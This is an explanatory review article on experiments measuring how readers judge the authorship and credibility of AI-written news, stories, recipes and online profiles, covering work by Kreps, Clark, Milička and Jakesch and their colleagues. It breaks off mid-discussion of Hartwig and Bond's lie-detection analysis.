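# Why readers misjudge AI-written text: Jakesch et al. and related studies

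## What counts as misjudging AI-written text, and what did the GPT-2 news experiments show?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user supplies an opening sentence, the program adds a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. For years the results became incoherent within a few sentences. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a news report or story that stayed coherent for several paragraphs. Researchers soon began showing such texts to ordinary readers, and found that many believed them or thought a person had written them. Since then, researchers in a small field have run experiments to try to establish how often readers make these mistakes, and why.

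OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because its staff feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media. It released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. The experiments that founded the field used these two models, which are weak by 2026 standards.

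### Two kinds of judgement

Readers can misjudge AI-written text in two ways. They can make a wrong source judgement, which is a decision about whether a person or a machine wrote the text. They can also give it a credibility rating, meaning a rating of how believable it is, that is higher or lower than the text deserves. A credibility rating doesn't show who the reader thinks wrote the text. Someone may trust a weather report while knowing that a program wrote it, or dismiss a tabloid story as invention while assuming that a person wrote it.

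The hit rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of machine-written texts that readers correctly call machine-written. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of human-written texts that readers wrongly call machine-written. In *Perceptions of Human and Machine-Generated Articles* (Tewari, Zabounidis and colleagues, 2021), 30 participants each read 12 news articles, half by journalists and half by a GPT-2 model with about 350 million parameters. After each article, they said whether a human or a computer had written it. They mistook 47% of the GPT-2 articles for human work, so their hit rate was 53%. They recognised about 70% of the human articles, so their false alarm rate was about 30%. Because there were equal numbers of each kind, overall accuracy is the average of 53% and 70%, or roughly 61%.

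Chance accuracy is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when machines wrote half the texts. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that readers scored about 52% on short news articles by GPT-3, barely above chance, compared with 86% on articles by a control model. A reader can also score 50% on such a set without guessing, by answering "human" every time, which gives a hit rate of zero and no false alarms.

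To explain such scores, researchers look at cues, which are features of a text, such as grammatical errors, that readers may take as signs of who wrote it. Cue validity is how strongly a feature is associated with machine or human authorship, and cue use is how strongly it influences readers' judgements about who wrote the text. Readers can rely heavily on a cue with no validity or overlook a valid one.

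Much of the early evidence comes from three teams. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, asked Americans how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. Clark and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked readers to distinguish stories, news and recipes written by people from those written by GPT-2 and GPT-3, and tried to train them to do it better. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman asked people to judge whether online dating, host and freelancer profiles were written by a person or by AI, and found that they failed partly because they relied on the same unreliable cues.

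### The story of the seized ship

Sarah Kreps is a political scientist at Cornell University. Miles McCain was at Stanford when the article appeared, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. They ran their three experiments between July and October 2019. The journal published the article online in November 2020 and in print in spring 2022.

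The first experiment used a New York Times report from May 2019. North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations had called a news conference to protest against the American seizure of a cargo ship, the *Wise Honest*. The researchers used the opening of the report as a prompt and generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions of GPT-2. They then picked the best few by hand, looking for clean grammar, correct titles for named officials and text that stayed on its subject, to imitate a propagandist with decent English and some spare time.

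About 500 people per model size took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each read one story, either a machine continuation or the Times original, and rated it very credible, somewhat credible, not very credible or not at all credible. More than half had a college degree, compared with about a third of American adults, and Democrats were over-represented. Kreps and McCain thought that such a sample would, if anything, be better at spotting mistakes than the general public.

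Between 60% and 72% of readers found stories by the smallest GPT-2 model tested credible. When OpenAI announced the 774-million-parameter version in August 2019, it compared that 72% with 83% for the genuine New York Times report. Solaiman and colleagues reported that around 75% of readers found the two larger models' stories credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the Times. One story by the middle-sized model scored higher than the genuine report.

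The mistakes in the stories make these figures more surprising. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) gives examples of mistakes that led the team to discard an output. In one, a congressman chairs a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another explains DPRK, the initials of North Korea's official name, as those of Kim Jong Un's father. Yet both mistakes also appear in the stories that the appendix says readers saw. The team evidently picked stories less strictly than they described, at least for the smallest model, and most readers still found that model's stories credible. The largest model made similar mistakes. In one of its stories, a diplomat defends the seizure of a different ship, the *Maersk Alabama*.

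### Immigration stories and a warning

The second experiment brought in politics. In September 2019, 1,506 respondents each read one story about Central American migrants, and the team varied two things in a 3 × 3 design. The political angle came from the outlet behind the original: the Huffington Post for the left, the Associated Press for the centre, Fox News for the right. Respondents then saw either the original, or a continuation of its opening by the largest GPT-2, or the same continuation under a disclaimer. Two coders ranked the machine's outputs for quality, and the team used the winner. (The article has GPT-2 starting from two sentences of each original; the stories printed in the appendix share only the first.)

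Both partisanship and the disclaimer affected how credible people found the stories. On the four-point scale, Democrats gave the left-leaning machine-written story a mean of 2.86 without the disclaimer and 2.51 with it. The midpoint is 2.5, so the disclaimer moved them from mild belief to roughly neutral. Democrats as a group were also more sceptical of the stories than Republicans and more inclined to rate a story lower after seeing the disclaimer.

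Reading the stories did not change opinions on policy. Respondents were asked afterwards whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants and whether they favoured more wall along the Mexican border. Republicans still supported the wall and Democrats still opposed it, whatever they had read. One short story is unlikely to change anyone's mind, and persuasion may be the wrong effect to look for. Kreps and McCain themselves pointed out, in Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, that Russia's propagandists in 2016 wanted to entrench American attitudes rather than change them, which a test for changed opinions would miss.

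The drop from 2.86 to 2.51 cannot be read as the effect of an AI label, because the disclaimer covered other problems too. It warned readers that the article might contain false or misleading information, possibly intended to provoke anger, then listed doctored images, false attributions, statements out of context and, last of all, AI-generated content. Any of these warnings could have lowered the ratings. I think most people would mark down a story that comes with a warning of falsehood, whoever wrote it.

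The team also never put the disclaimer on a human-written story, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer helped readers recognize machine-written text or simply lowered their trust in any story that carried it.

### Stories that nobody had picked

In the first two experiments, a person had chosen every machine-written story. For the third, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three models, all from the first sentence of the report on the ship. A short script then removed advertisements, newsletter prompts and unfinished last sentences, but discarded no stories. About 200 readers per model each read a different story.

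This time readers rated separately how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each from 1 to 4. The team added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a credibility score from 1 to 10. The journal article gives mean scores of 6.65, 6.72 and 6.93, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model was four times the size of the smallest and scored about a quarter of a point higher.

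In 2019 Kreps and McCain reported a mean score of 6.07 for the smallest model, significantly below the 6.72 and 6.91 of the two larger ones. In the journal version, the gap between the smallest and middle models shrank from 0.65 to 0.07. The appendix still contains a test in which the smallest model's distribution of scores differs sharply from the others', which is hard to reconcile with so small a gap in the means. The comparison between the two larger models changed less between the two versions, and OpenAI cited the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the largest model.

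### Were readers "largely incapable of distinguishing"?

Kreps and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text", but their experiments did not ask respondents to judge who wrote the story. The questionnaires covered whether the story was credible, whether the respondent would share it, and what the respondent thought of North Korea or immigration. In the preprint's abstract, Kreps and colleagues called the first experiment a test of "human detection" of AI text. In the journal version they changed this to "human perceptions", which is more accurate, but left the conclusion about distinguishing unchanged.

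The third experiment cannot support the claim because it had no human-written story for comparison. The other two did, but every machine story in them opened with the newspaper's own words. In the first experiment, the longer prompt was two paragraphs, about 90 words of real reporting with a dateline, a named ship and a correct date. The design is realistic, since a propagandist might well work this way, but it meant that readers rated a mix of Times and GPT-2 text.

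The lack of a statistically significant difference from the Times also doesn't show that the stories were equally credible. With 100 readers per story, and about three-quarters of them calling it credible, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two stories is roughly 12 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a real deficit of eight or ten points. To argue for equality, the team would have had to name in advance a difference too small to matter and then show that the true difference was smaller than that.

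Other researchers did ask readers whether a person or GPT-2 had written a text, with mixed results. Clark and colleagues found 57.9% accuracy, modestly but significantly above chance. Participants in the study by Tewari and colleagues were right about 61% of the time and rated the machine's articles as less credible than the journalists', but they were a small group, mostly students, who knew that a machine had written some of the articles. In *Show, Write, and Retrieve* (2021), crowdworkers judging news articles were right 73.6% of the time when the machine was the largest GPT-2 after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts). Solaiman and colleagues cite one study in which untrained readers scored 54% and another in which crowdworkers did no better than chance. "Largely incapable" therefore describes the lowest of these results well, but not the highest.

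The experiments show how readers react when they have no particular reason to think of machines, which a direct question about authorship would give them. In the third experiment, respondents could explain their ratings in their own words. A number of them suspected "fake news", but none suggested that the story had no human author. Because the question was about credibility, this is weak evidence of what they believed about authorship. It does suggest that in 2019 people who read a badly garbled news story thought of a liar or a careless reporter before they thought of a program.

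### Errors that readers noticed and forgave

The same comments show how people arrived at their ratings. One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another noticed a story's false claim that the United States does not sit on the UN Security Council. Others found stories credible because they had quotations, specific details or a neutral tone, or because the events fitted their idea of Donald Trump or of North Korea. Many noticed an inaccuracy or a lack of sources but still called the story credible because something like it could happen. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that believability mattered more than accuracy in these ratings, and that people tend to explain inaccuracies away.

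Factual errors were a somewhat valid cue that GPT-2 had written a text. Brown and colleagues explain why in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*: unlike a reporter, a model given a headline has no access to the specific facts behind it. Quotations and an even tone were much poorer cues because GPT-2 imitated them easily. Readers of the ship story seem to have given too little weight to the errors and too much to the journalistic style. This only loosely parallels the use of cues to identify authorship, because these readers were rating the story's credibility.

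Kreps and her co-authors saw some hope for media literacy teaching. Many readers had noticed the errors but didn't treat them as grounds for doubt, and it seems a course could teach that habit without first having to teach readers to spot errors. The argument is plausible, but it remained a conjecture because the team trained nobody. It also assumes that AI-written text will keep containing errors. Perceived accuracy varied more with model size than the other two parts of the credibility index did, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, already existed when the article came out.

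## Can brief training help readers recognise AI-written text?

Unlike Kreps and her co-authors, Elizabeth Clark and five colleagues at the University of Washington tried to teach their readers to recognise AI-written text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, they first measured how well readers did without help, then gave new readers one of three short lessons. The best lesson raised accuracy from 50% to 55%. In 2025 a team in Prague got a larger gain with a simpler method, telling readers after every answer which text was AI-written.

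### What untrained readers looked for

In the first stage, 780 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each judged whether five texts of a little over 100 words were "definitely" or "possibly" human-written, or "possibly" or "definitely" machine-generated. Each reader saw only one kind of text (stories, local news or recipes), with one model's work mixed with human writing. The stories all began "Once upon a time", and the human ones came from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. For news, the models received a real headline and first sentence to continue, and for recipes a title and a list of ingredients. The models also received three human-written samples of the genre to imitate. Readers judged only the text after the human-supplied opening, which appeared in bold, so unlike the readers of the ship story they knew which words to ignore.

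Readers' accuracy was 49.9% with GPT-3, down from 57.9% with GPT-2. It fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers of the GPT-3 sets called about two thirds of the texts human, although only about half were, and identified just 34% to 37% of the AI-written texts, depending on the genre. Yet they were no less confident than readers of the GPT-2 sets. With both models, about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

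The team labelled 150 randomly chosen explanations from readers of the GPT-3 sets to find out what had guided these judgements. Of the labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, 25% concerned content, such as whether the text was accurate or made sense, and 28% concerned what machines can and cannot write. Readers cited formality, clarity and grammatical errors as evidence of a human author and also of a machine. One reader thought a missing Oxford comma pointed to a person because a computer would have included it, while another thought no bot could have produced such correct punctuation.

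Many readers underestimated the models. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea, and one reader took that wish as a sign of a human author because a machine would not understand it. Another reader reasoned that a text with quotations had to be human because AI cannot interview people, but a language model can make quotations up.

The 47% may overstate how much readers relied on form. Only those who answered "definitely human-written" had to explain their answer. The survey asked everyone else what they would change to make the text seem more human, which invites corrections to grammar and style even from readers who had judged the text on other grounds.

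### Three short lessons

For the second stage, Clark and colleagues recruited 1,170 new workers and gave each of them one of three lessons before showing them the same GPT-3 and human texts. The first lesson was a set of written instructions to look for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. This advice came partly from a pilot with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in language processing, in which the most accurate judges looked at features like repetition and seldom mentioned style.

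The second lesson consisted of three practice rounds. Readers guessed who had written a text, then saw the right answer and a short explanation, for instance that a story was repetitive and did not seem to go anywhere. The third used the same passages but set each beside a text from the other source with the same opening, and asked which of the two was the machine's. (The team also tried having people rewrite machine text to make it sound more human, but most of them dropped out.)

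Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the examples and 53% after the paired comparisons. Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain over the untrained readers, and only when the team pooled all three genres. The gain from the examples was 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, none of them significant alone. The non-significant result for stories is weak evidence against a benefit, because the team required a p-value below about 0.003 instead of the usual 0.05 to allow for the many comparisons. The samples were also small enough, at 650 judgements per group, that the margin of error on a difference is five or six points. The comparison is weaker still because the untrained scores came from the first stage and not from a fresh control group.

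The examples changed the reasons readers gave for their answers. Reasons about content doubled to 50% of labels, while reasons about form fell from 47% to about 33%. Some readers may have repeated the kind of reason they had just seen in the practice rounds. Readers also became more confident, with the share of "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to about 65%, three times the rise in accuracy.

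### Better discrimination or more suspicion?

A lesson can raise the hit rate by helping readers tell the two kinds of text apart, or by making them call more texts machine-written, whether or not they are. The published tables contain enough data to separate these effects. If we assume that readers judge 50 human and 50 GPT-3 texts in each genre, we can use the hit rate to calculate how many machine texts they catch, and then the share of "human" answers to calculate how many human texts they wrongly call machine-written.

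| Genre and training | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, none | 18 | 20 | −0.10 |
| Stories, examples | 26.5 | 20 | 0.34 |
| News, none | 18.5 | 16 | 0.14 |
| News, examples | 22.5 | 19.5 | 0.15 |
| Recipes, none | 17 | 17 | 0.01 |
| Recipes, examples | 25.5 | 19 | 0.32 |

With stories, trained readers caught eight or nine more machine texts without wrongly accusing more human writers, so they had become better at telling the two apart. With news, they caught four more but wrongly accused three or four more human writers, so most of the apparent improvement came from being more suspicious. A teacher who applied the news training to a class of honest students would accuse more of them than before.

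The last column gives d′ ("d-prime"), a single number that measures how well readers tell AI-written from human-written text, separately from any leaning towards one answer. It is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of zero means readers can't tell the two apart at all, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% accuracy for someone with no leaning. The examples raised d′ from around zero to about a third for stories and recipes, and hardly changed it for news. These figures are rough because the published rates are rounded and the real mix of texts was probably not exactly half and half.

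Clark's team suggested that the examples helped most with stories because they overcame readers' belief that machines cannot be creative. If so, the training corrected one mistaken belief but taught readers little about how GPT-3 writes. Researchers still cite the 55% as if it applied to training in general. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicions about authorship in Amazon reviews, uses it to support the statement that training does not close the gap. The 55% supports that statement only for very brief training, since Clark's team used just three practice texts.

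### An answer after every pair

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave readers more practice and no advice. They took Czech texts from a collection covering many genres, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue the first 500 words of each in the same style. They then paired an excerpt of roughly 100 words from GPT-4o's continuation with one of similar length from the author's own, which gave 672 pairs matched for topic and genre.

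The 254 participants, all native speakers of Czech with an average age of 24, each saw 17 of these pairs and three more that tested their attention. They said which text was easier to read, which one they thought a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. A randomly chosen half learned the right answer after every pair, while the others saw their results only at the end.

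Readers with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those without. The feedback group also improved during the session, with the odds of a correct answer rising by about 5% with each pair, while the other group stayed level. If that rise were steady, a group averaging 65% would go from about 53% correct on the first pair to about 75% on the last. The actual results were noisy, but the session average probably understates how good these readers had become by the end.

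At the start, readers tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, but in about 70% of pairs they found GPT-4o's text easier. The odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher without feedback when the human text seemed more readable, and a little over three times higher with feedback, so readers had partly unlearned the assumption.

They also had expectations about style. The team scored the texts on eight dimensions of Czech style and found that people without feedback did better when the AI text was more static than its human counterpart (heavier on nouns than verbs), more formal and prepared, more cohesive, or spread over more topics. Milička and colleagues infer that these readers expected AI to write like an administrator or a scientist, and misjudged texts when it didn't. None of the four differences had a significant effect in the feedback group,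 and the team takes this as a sign that feedback had corrected the stereotype. The evidence for this is weaker than for readability. For example, the estimated effect of formality was similar without feedback (−0.33) and with it (−0.28), and it lost significance partly because the second estimate was less precise.

The result on confidence may matter more in practice. Both groups were about equally confident on average. But when people without feedback rated their confidence 7 out of 7, they were right less than half the time and made more errors than at any other level. People with feedback did best when they were most certain. Clark's worked examples had made readers more confident but not much more accurate. The Czech readers who were told the answer over seventeen rounds seem to have learned when to trust their own judgement.

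### Why did feedback fail in an earlier experiment?

In an earlier study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, feedback failed to clearly improve accuracy. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) told half of 1,000 Americans after each judgement whether they had been right, and those readers scored 51.2%. The odds of a correct answer were 1.04 times as high with feedback as without it (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.11). The gap between the two Czech groups corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, which is well above that interval, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the failure.

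The experiments differed in several ways. The Americans judged 12 freelancer profiles one at a time, while the Czechs judged pairs, which is statistically easier because two texts offer two chances to notice something. For a reader with discrimination d′ and no leaning either way, standard theory predicts an accuracy of Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. By these formulas, the Czech groups' accuracies of 65.1% and 55.4% would fall to about 61% and 54% on single texts. The pair format therefore somewhat inflates the benefit of feedback, but it can't have created it.

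Pairs may also help in ways that the formula leaves out. The two texts had the same topic and genre, so any differences between them were more likely to come from the author. After 17 pairs, a reader had also seen 34 labelled texts, almost three times as many as the Americans. There is little evidence on the format itself. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) found 57% accuracy on single texts and 78% when readers compared social media comments side by side. Given 57% on single texts, the formula predicts only about 60% for pairs. The comments were different material, though, perhaps with more obvious signs of their origin, and Chein and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the same texts both ways. Clark's paired lesson did no better than her single examples, but her readers were then tested on single texts.

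The number of rounds explains at most part of the conflict. If their accuracy rose steadily, as described above, the Czech readers would have averaged about 60% over their first 12 pairs. That is equivalent to about 57% on single texts, still well above the Americans' result. More rounds also do not reliably improve accuracy. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that accuracy on news articles declined after about 30 judgements, which they attributed to fatigue. *TURING* (2026), another study of readers' ability to identify AI text, found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%.

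The model that generated the texts seems the most promising remaining explanation. Jakesch's team had fine-tuned GPT-3 on tens of thousands of real profiles from the same website, and generated text at a setting that allows considerable variety. Milička's team used GPT-4o as a general assistant, at a setting that makes it choose the most likely next word each time. Feedback can only help if the same signs recur across texts, and GPT-4o's probably did, even across genres. A model fine-tuned to write like the freelancers on one website may show few such signs. Language could also matter, because models see far less Czech than English in training, which is partly why Milička's team chose it. GPT-4o's Czech may therefore have been recognisable more often than its English would have been. Neither team varied the model or the language while giving feedback, so both explanations remain untested.

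Motivation may also matter. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues had students play a game in which a passage began with human writing and a model, usually GPT-2, often took over at some point. Players read one sentence at a time and tried to spot the switch, and the game revealed the answer after every round. One group received course credit just for playing and did not improve despite the feedback (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The other received credit according to its score, along with a detailed guide to the errors that models make, and did improve (0.42). Because the second group had both the guide and the incentive, the experiment can't show which one helped. Money alone did not improve accuracy in a parallel experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, and the Czech readers learned without a guide, so an incentive doesn't look sufficient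 and a guide doesn't look necessary.

Older results with GPT-2 also suggest that the choice of readers matters. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), crowdworkers did so poorly that the researchers turned to "expert raters", whose accuracy passed 70% on the longest excerpts. Regular practice outside the laboratory may help more than any of these lessons. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found readers who were good at detecting AI-written text without any training or feedback.

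Clark's and Milička's teams tested their readers immediately after training, on text from the same model that had generated the practice material. The Czech readers may have learned to recognise AI writing in general, or only GPT-4o's Czech at one setting. Finding out would require testing them again weeks later on text from a different model.

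## Which cues mislead readers, and how much of the error do they explain?

The Americans who did not improve with feedback were wrong nearly half the time, but their answers were not random. Jakesch and colleagues found that people tended to suspect the same profiles, whether a person or an AI had written them. The team then measured which features of a text aroused suspicion and whether AI-written profiles actually had more of them.

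### Hosts, daters and freelancers

All the texts were self-presentations, short descriptions that people post of themselves where strangers have to decide whether to trust them. In the first of three main experiments, 2,000 Americans each read 16 host profiles of 30 to 60 words from the home-rental site Airbnb. In the second, 1,000 people read 12 profiles of 60 to 90 words from the dating site OkCupid, and in the third another 1,000 read 12 from Guru, a site where companies hire freelancers. Half of the profiles were real. The team generated the other half with models fine-tuned on each site's profiles, using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for Airbnb and a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 for the other two sites. About one in twenty generated sentences also appeared word for word in the real profiles.

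Readers answered on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The team counted "not sure" and the two answers on the AI side as suspicion, which made 46.2% of answers suspicious and 53.8% "human".

Overall accuracy was 51.7%, with 52.2% for host profiles and between 50% and 52% for dating and freelancer profiles. With more than 50,000 judgements, chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 50%, but the difference is far too small to be useful. Half of the OkCupid readers were offered a $3 bonus, on top of a $1.40 fee, for getting at least 9 of their 12 profiles right. They scored 51.6%, compared with 51.4% for those without the offer. Guru readers scored 50.3% without feedback and less than a point higher with it. Readers over 50 did slightly better than younger ones (53% compared with 51%), while technical knowledge and time spent on a profile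 made no difference.

Readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict, a sign that they were not simply guessing. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means people agree only as often as their overall rates of answering would produce by chance and 1 means they always agree. Two readers of the same profile gave the same verdict about 54% of the time instead of 50%, so most of what went into a verdict was personal to the reader and only a small part was shared. In a preprint of the paper, Jakesch and colleagues calculated that if valid cues had produced this much agreement, readers would have been right 62% to 66% of the time. They were right 51.7% of the time, which means that the true source accounts for only about 2% of the differences in how much suspicion the profiles attracted.

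### From stated reasons to measured cues

Halfway through the task, the team asked each reader to explain one verdict, and two researchers sorted 800 of the explanations into themes. About 40% concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Specific detail was the most common reason readers gave for thinking that a person had written a profile, and they also mentioned families, warmth and the use of "I". One reader judged a profile to be AI-written because they thought a full-time manager at a nuclear plant would not travel enough to care about hotel amenities. Like Clark's readers, they disagreed about grammatical errors, citing them as a sign of AI in 7% of the explanations and as a sign of a person in 5%.

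People often don't know why they reached a judgement, so the team used these explanations only as a source of ideas. It computed about 180 features of each profile, such as its length, the proportion of words about family, and how many of its word pairs were rare. Computers can't easily measure whether a text makes sense, so another 1,300 people, who weren't asked who wrote the profiles, judged whether they were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. Two or three people labelled each profile. They called 13.6% of the AI-written profiles nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% repetitive, against 7.1%, but found grammatical problems in fewer of them (14.8% against 19.6%).

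The team then used a fifth of the profiles to reduce the long list to 15 features, and fitted two regressions to most of the remaining profiles. One measured cue use by estimating how each feature, with the others held constant, changed the odds that a reader would suspect AI. The other measured cue validity by estimating how each feature changed the odds that AI had written the profile. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the two need separating because a judge can fail either when a text contains no valid cues or when the judge ignores or misuses the ones it contains.

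### Valid, reversed and uninformative cues

An odds ratio above 1 means that text with more of a feature is more likely to be suspected of being AI-written, or to actually be AI-written, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely.

| Cue | Effect on suspicion (odds ratio) | Link with AI authorship (odds ratio) | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Valid |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Valid |
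| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Reversed |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Reversed |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Reversed |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Reversed |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | Uninformative |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | Uninformative |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of AI, though they gave repetition far too little weight. They read four other cues backwards, including rare word pairs and long words, which they associated with AI even though people had used more of both. This is probably because the models tend to produce likely words, and the team's settings made the least likely ones rarer still.

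First-person pronouns and family words are the paper's best-known examples of misleading cues. They were about equally common in AI-written and human-written profiles, presumably because the models had learned from fine-tuning how often real hosts and daters mention themselves and their children. A reader who trusted a profile because it mentioned a wife was relying on a flawed heuristic, a rule of thumb based on a cue that is uninformative or points the wrong way, but would have done no worse than chance. The evidence of no association is firmer for family words than for pronouns, whose 95% confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.12 leaves room for a modest association in either direction.

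Length, which the table omits, swayed readers slightly more than family words did. They judged longer profiles more human (0.90), although length had no significant link with whether a person or an AI wrote the profile. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes similar flawed heuristics about writing style among people judging health advice.

### How much does one family word matter?

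Jakesch and colleagues write that nonsensical profiles were "10.5% more likely" to arouse suspicion, but an odds ratio of 1.105 means that the odds rose by 10.5%, and the probability rose by less. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At the average suspicion of 46%, the odds are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85. Multiplying them by the odds ratio for family words, 0.91, gives about 0.78, or a probability of 44%. More family words lowered suspicion by about two percentage points.

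The meaning of each odds ratio depends on the unit. Judging from the published figures, the team appears to have standardised its features, so each odds ratio describes a change of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The regression's constant corresponds to 46% suspicion, as expected if zero represents an average profile. Profile length also supports this reading, because the profiles ran from 28 to 97 words and an odds ratio of 0.90 for every extra word would have reduced suspicion of the longest ones to almost nothing.

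For family words, a standard deviation is about 1.5% of a profile's words, or roughly one extra word in a profile of average length. So a single "wife" or "son" lowered suspicion by about two percentage points. If each additional word has the same effect, about 39% of readers would suspect a profile of average length with three such words, instead of 46%. No single cue changed many readers' judgments, but a writer could combine several.

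### Profiles selected to seem human

Three smaller experiments, with about 200 readers each, tested whether this worked. The team generated many new profiles for each site and used earlier readers' verdicts to predict which would seem human. For OkCupid it made the predictions with the regression, for Airbnb with a small GPT-2 model trained on the verdicts, and for Guru with both. It kept the top 20% and drew 100 profiles at random from those. New readers saw them mixed with 100 ordinary AI-written profiles and 100 human-written ones.

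Readers rated the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary AI-written profiles and 51.7% for the real ones. For selected Guru profiles, the figure was 71%. One of these describes a mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa who loves to make people laugh and is "very well at reading people". The grammatical error should have made readers less likely to rate the profile human, but the mention of family presumably offset it.

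Jakesch and colleagues call such text "more human than human", but they compared AI-written profiles selected for their predicted effect on readers with unselected real ones. If they had also selected the top fifth of the real profiles, those might well have scored just as high. The comparison still represents the danger fairly, because a fraudster can generate a thousand profiles and post the best, while an honest host writes one. But the evidence about cues is the 14-point difference between the selected and the ordinary AI-written profiles.

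That difference shows that readers' verdicts are predictable enough to exploit, but not which cue was responsible, because the selected profiles differed from the others in many ways at once. The GPT-2 model used for Airbnb was never given a list of cues. The team did not run a direct test, which would add or remove the mention of the wife and son in one profile and change nothing else.

### Weak evidence or misused evidence?

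On profiles the team had held back, the regression predicted readers' verdicts with 57.6% accuracy, and a GPT-2 model trained on the verdicts reached 58.1%. Always predicting "human" would have scored 54%. Readers agreed with each other so little that no prediction from the text alone could have done much better than the two models. If suspicion roughly followed a bell curve across profiles, the readers' kappa of 0.07 puts the limit at about 61%. The measured cues therefore capture a good part of what readers had in common, and the rest of each verdict depended on the individual reader.

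Flawed heuristics lowered readers' accuracy by about three percentage points at most, compared with judging profiles only by whether they seemed nonsensical or repetitive. Individual labellers applied those two labels to AI-written profiles 9.6 percentage points more often than to human-written ones, adding the gaps for nonsense and repetition together. A single reader who relied on the two cues would therefore have been right about 55% of the time at best. Jakesch and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 58.8%, for a rule that calls a profile AI-written if at least one in three labellers found it nonsensical or repetitive. They conclude that readers could have done as well by using those cues alone, but the rule pools the impressions of two or three people, while each reader had only their own.

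Readers could do better by also reading the reversed cues correctly and treating rare word pairs as a sign of a human writer. The published fit of the second regression implies that a reader who weighted all 15 features correctly would identify the source of roughly 62% of the profiles and be wrong about 38% of the time. Actual readers were wrong about 48% of the time. By that estimate, misused cues explain about a fifth of the errors, and nobody could avoid the rest using these 15 features alone. Readers may not be able to avoid even that fifth, since no one can judge the rarity of word pairs at a glance. But the texts may contain valid cues that the team did not measure.

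Because valid cues were scarce, readers could also learn little from feedback. People labelled only about one profile in ten as repetitive, so a reader of 12 profiles would have seen one or two, and humans had written many of the repetitive profiles.

### The same question about lies

Psychologists had already debated whether people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs away. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 24,483 judges and found that people tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

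Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other by combining earlier studies. They first compared the cues people say they associate with lying with the cues that correlate with their verdicts. In surveys, people most often say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact correlated only weakly with actual verdicts (−0.15). Seeming incompetent correlated much more strongly. This is a good reason to be cautious about people's explanations of their own judgments, including those that Clark's readers gave.

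They then compared use with validity for 57 cues. The correlation was 0.59: the better a behaviour indicated lying, the more it tended to influence judges. Judges gave many cues too much weight, but there was no cue whose direction they had clearly reversed. Finally, Hartwig and Bond split accuracy, expressed as a correlation between verdict and truth, into three factors:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

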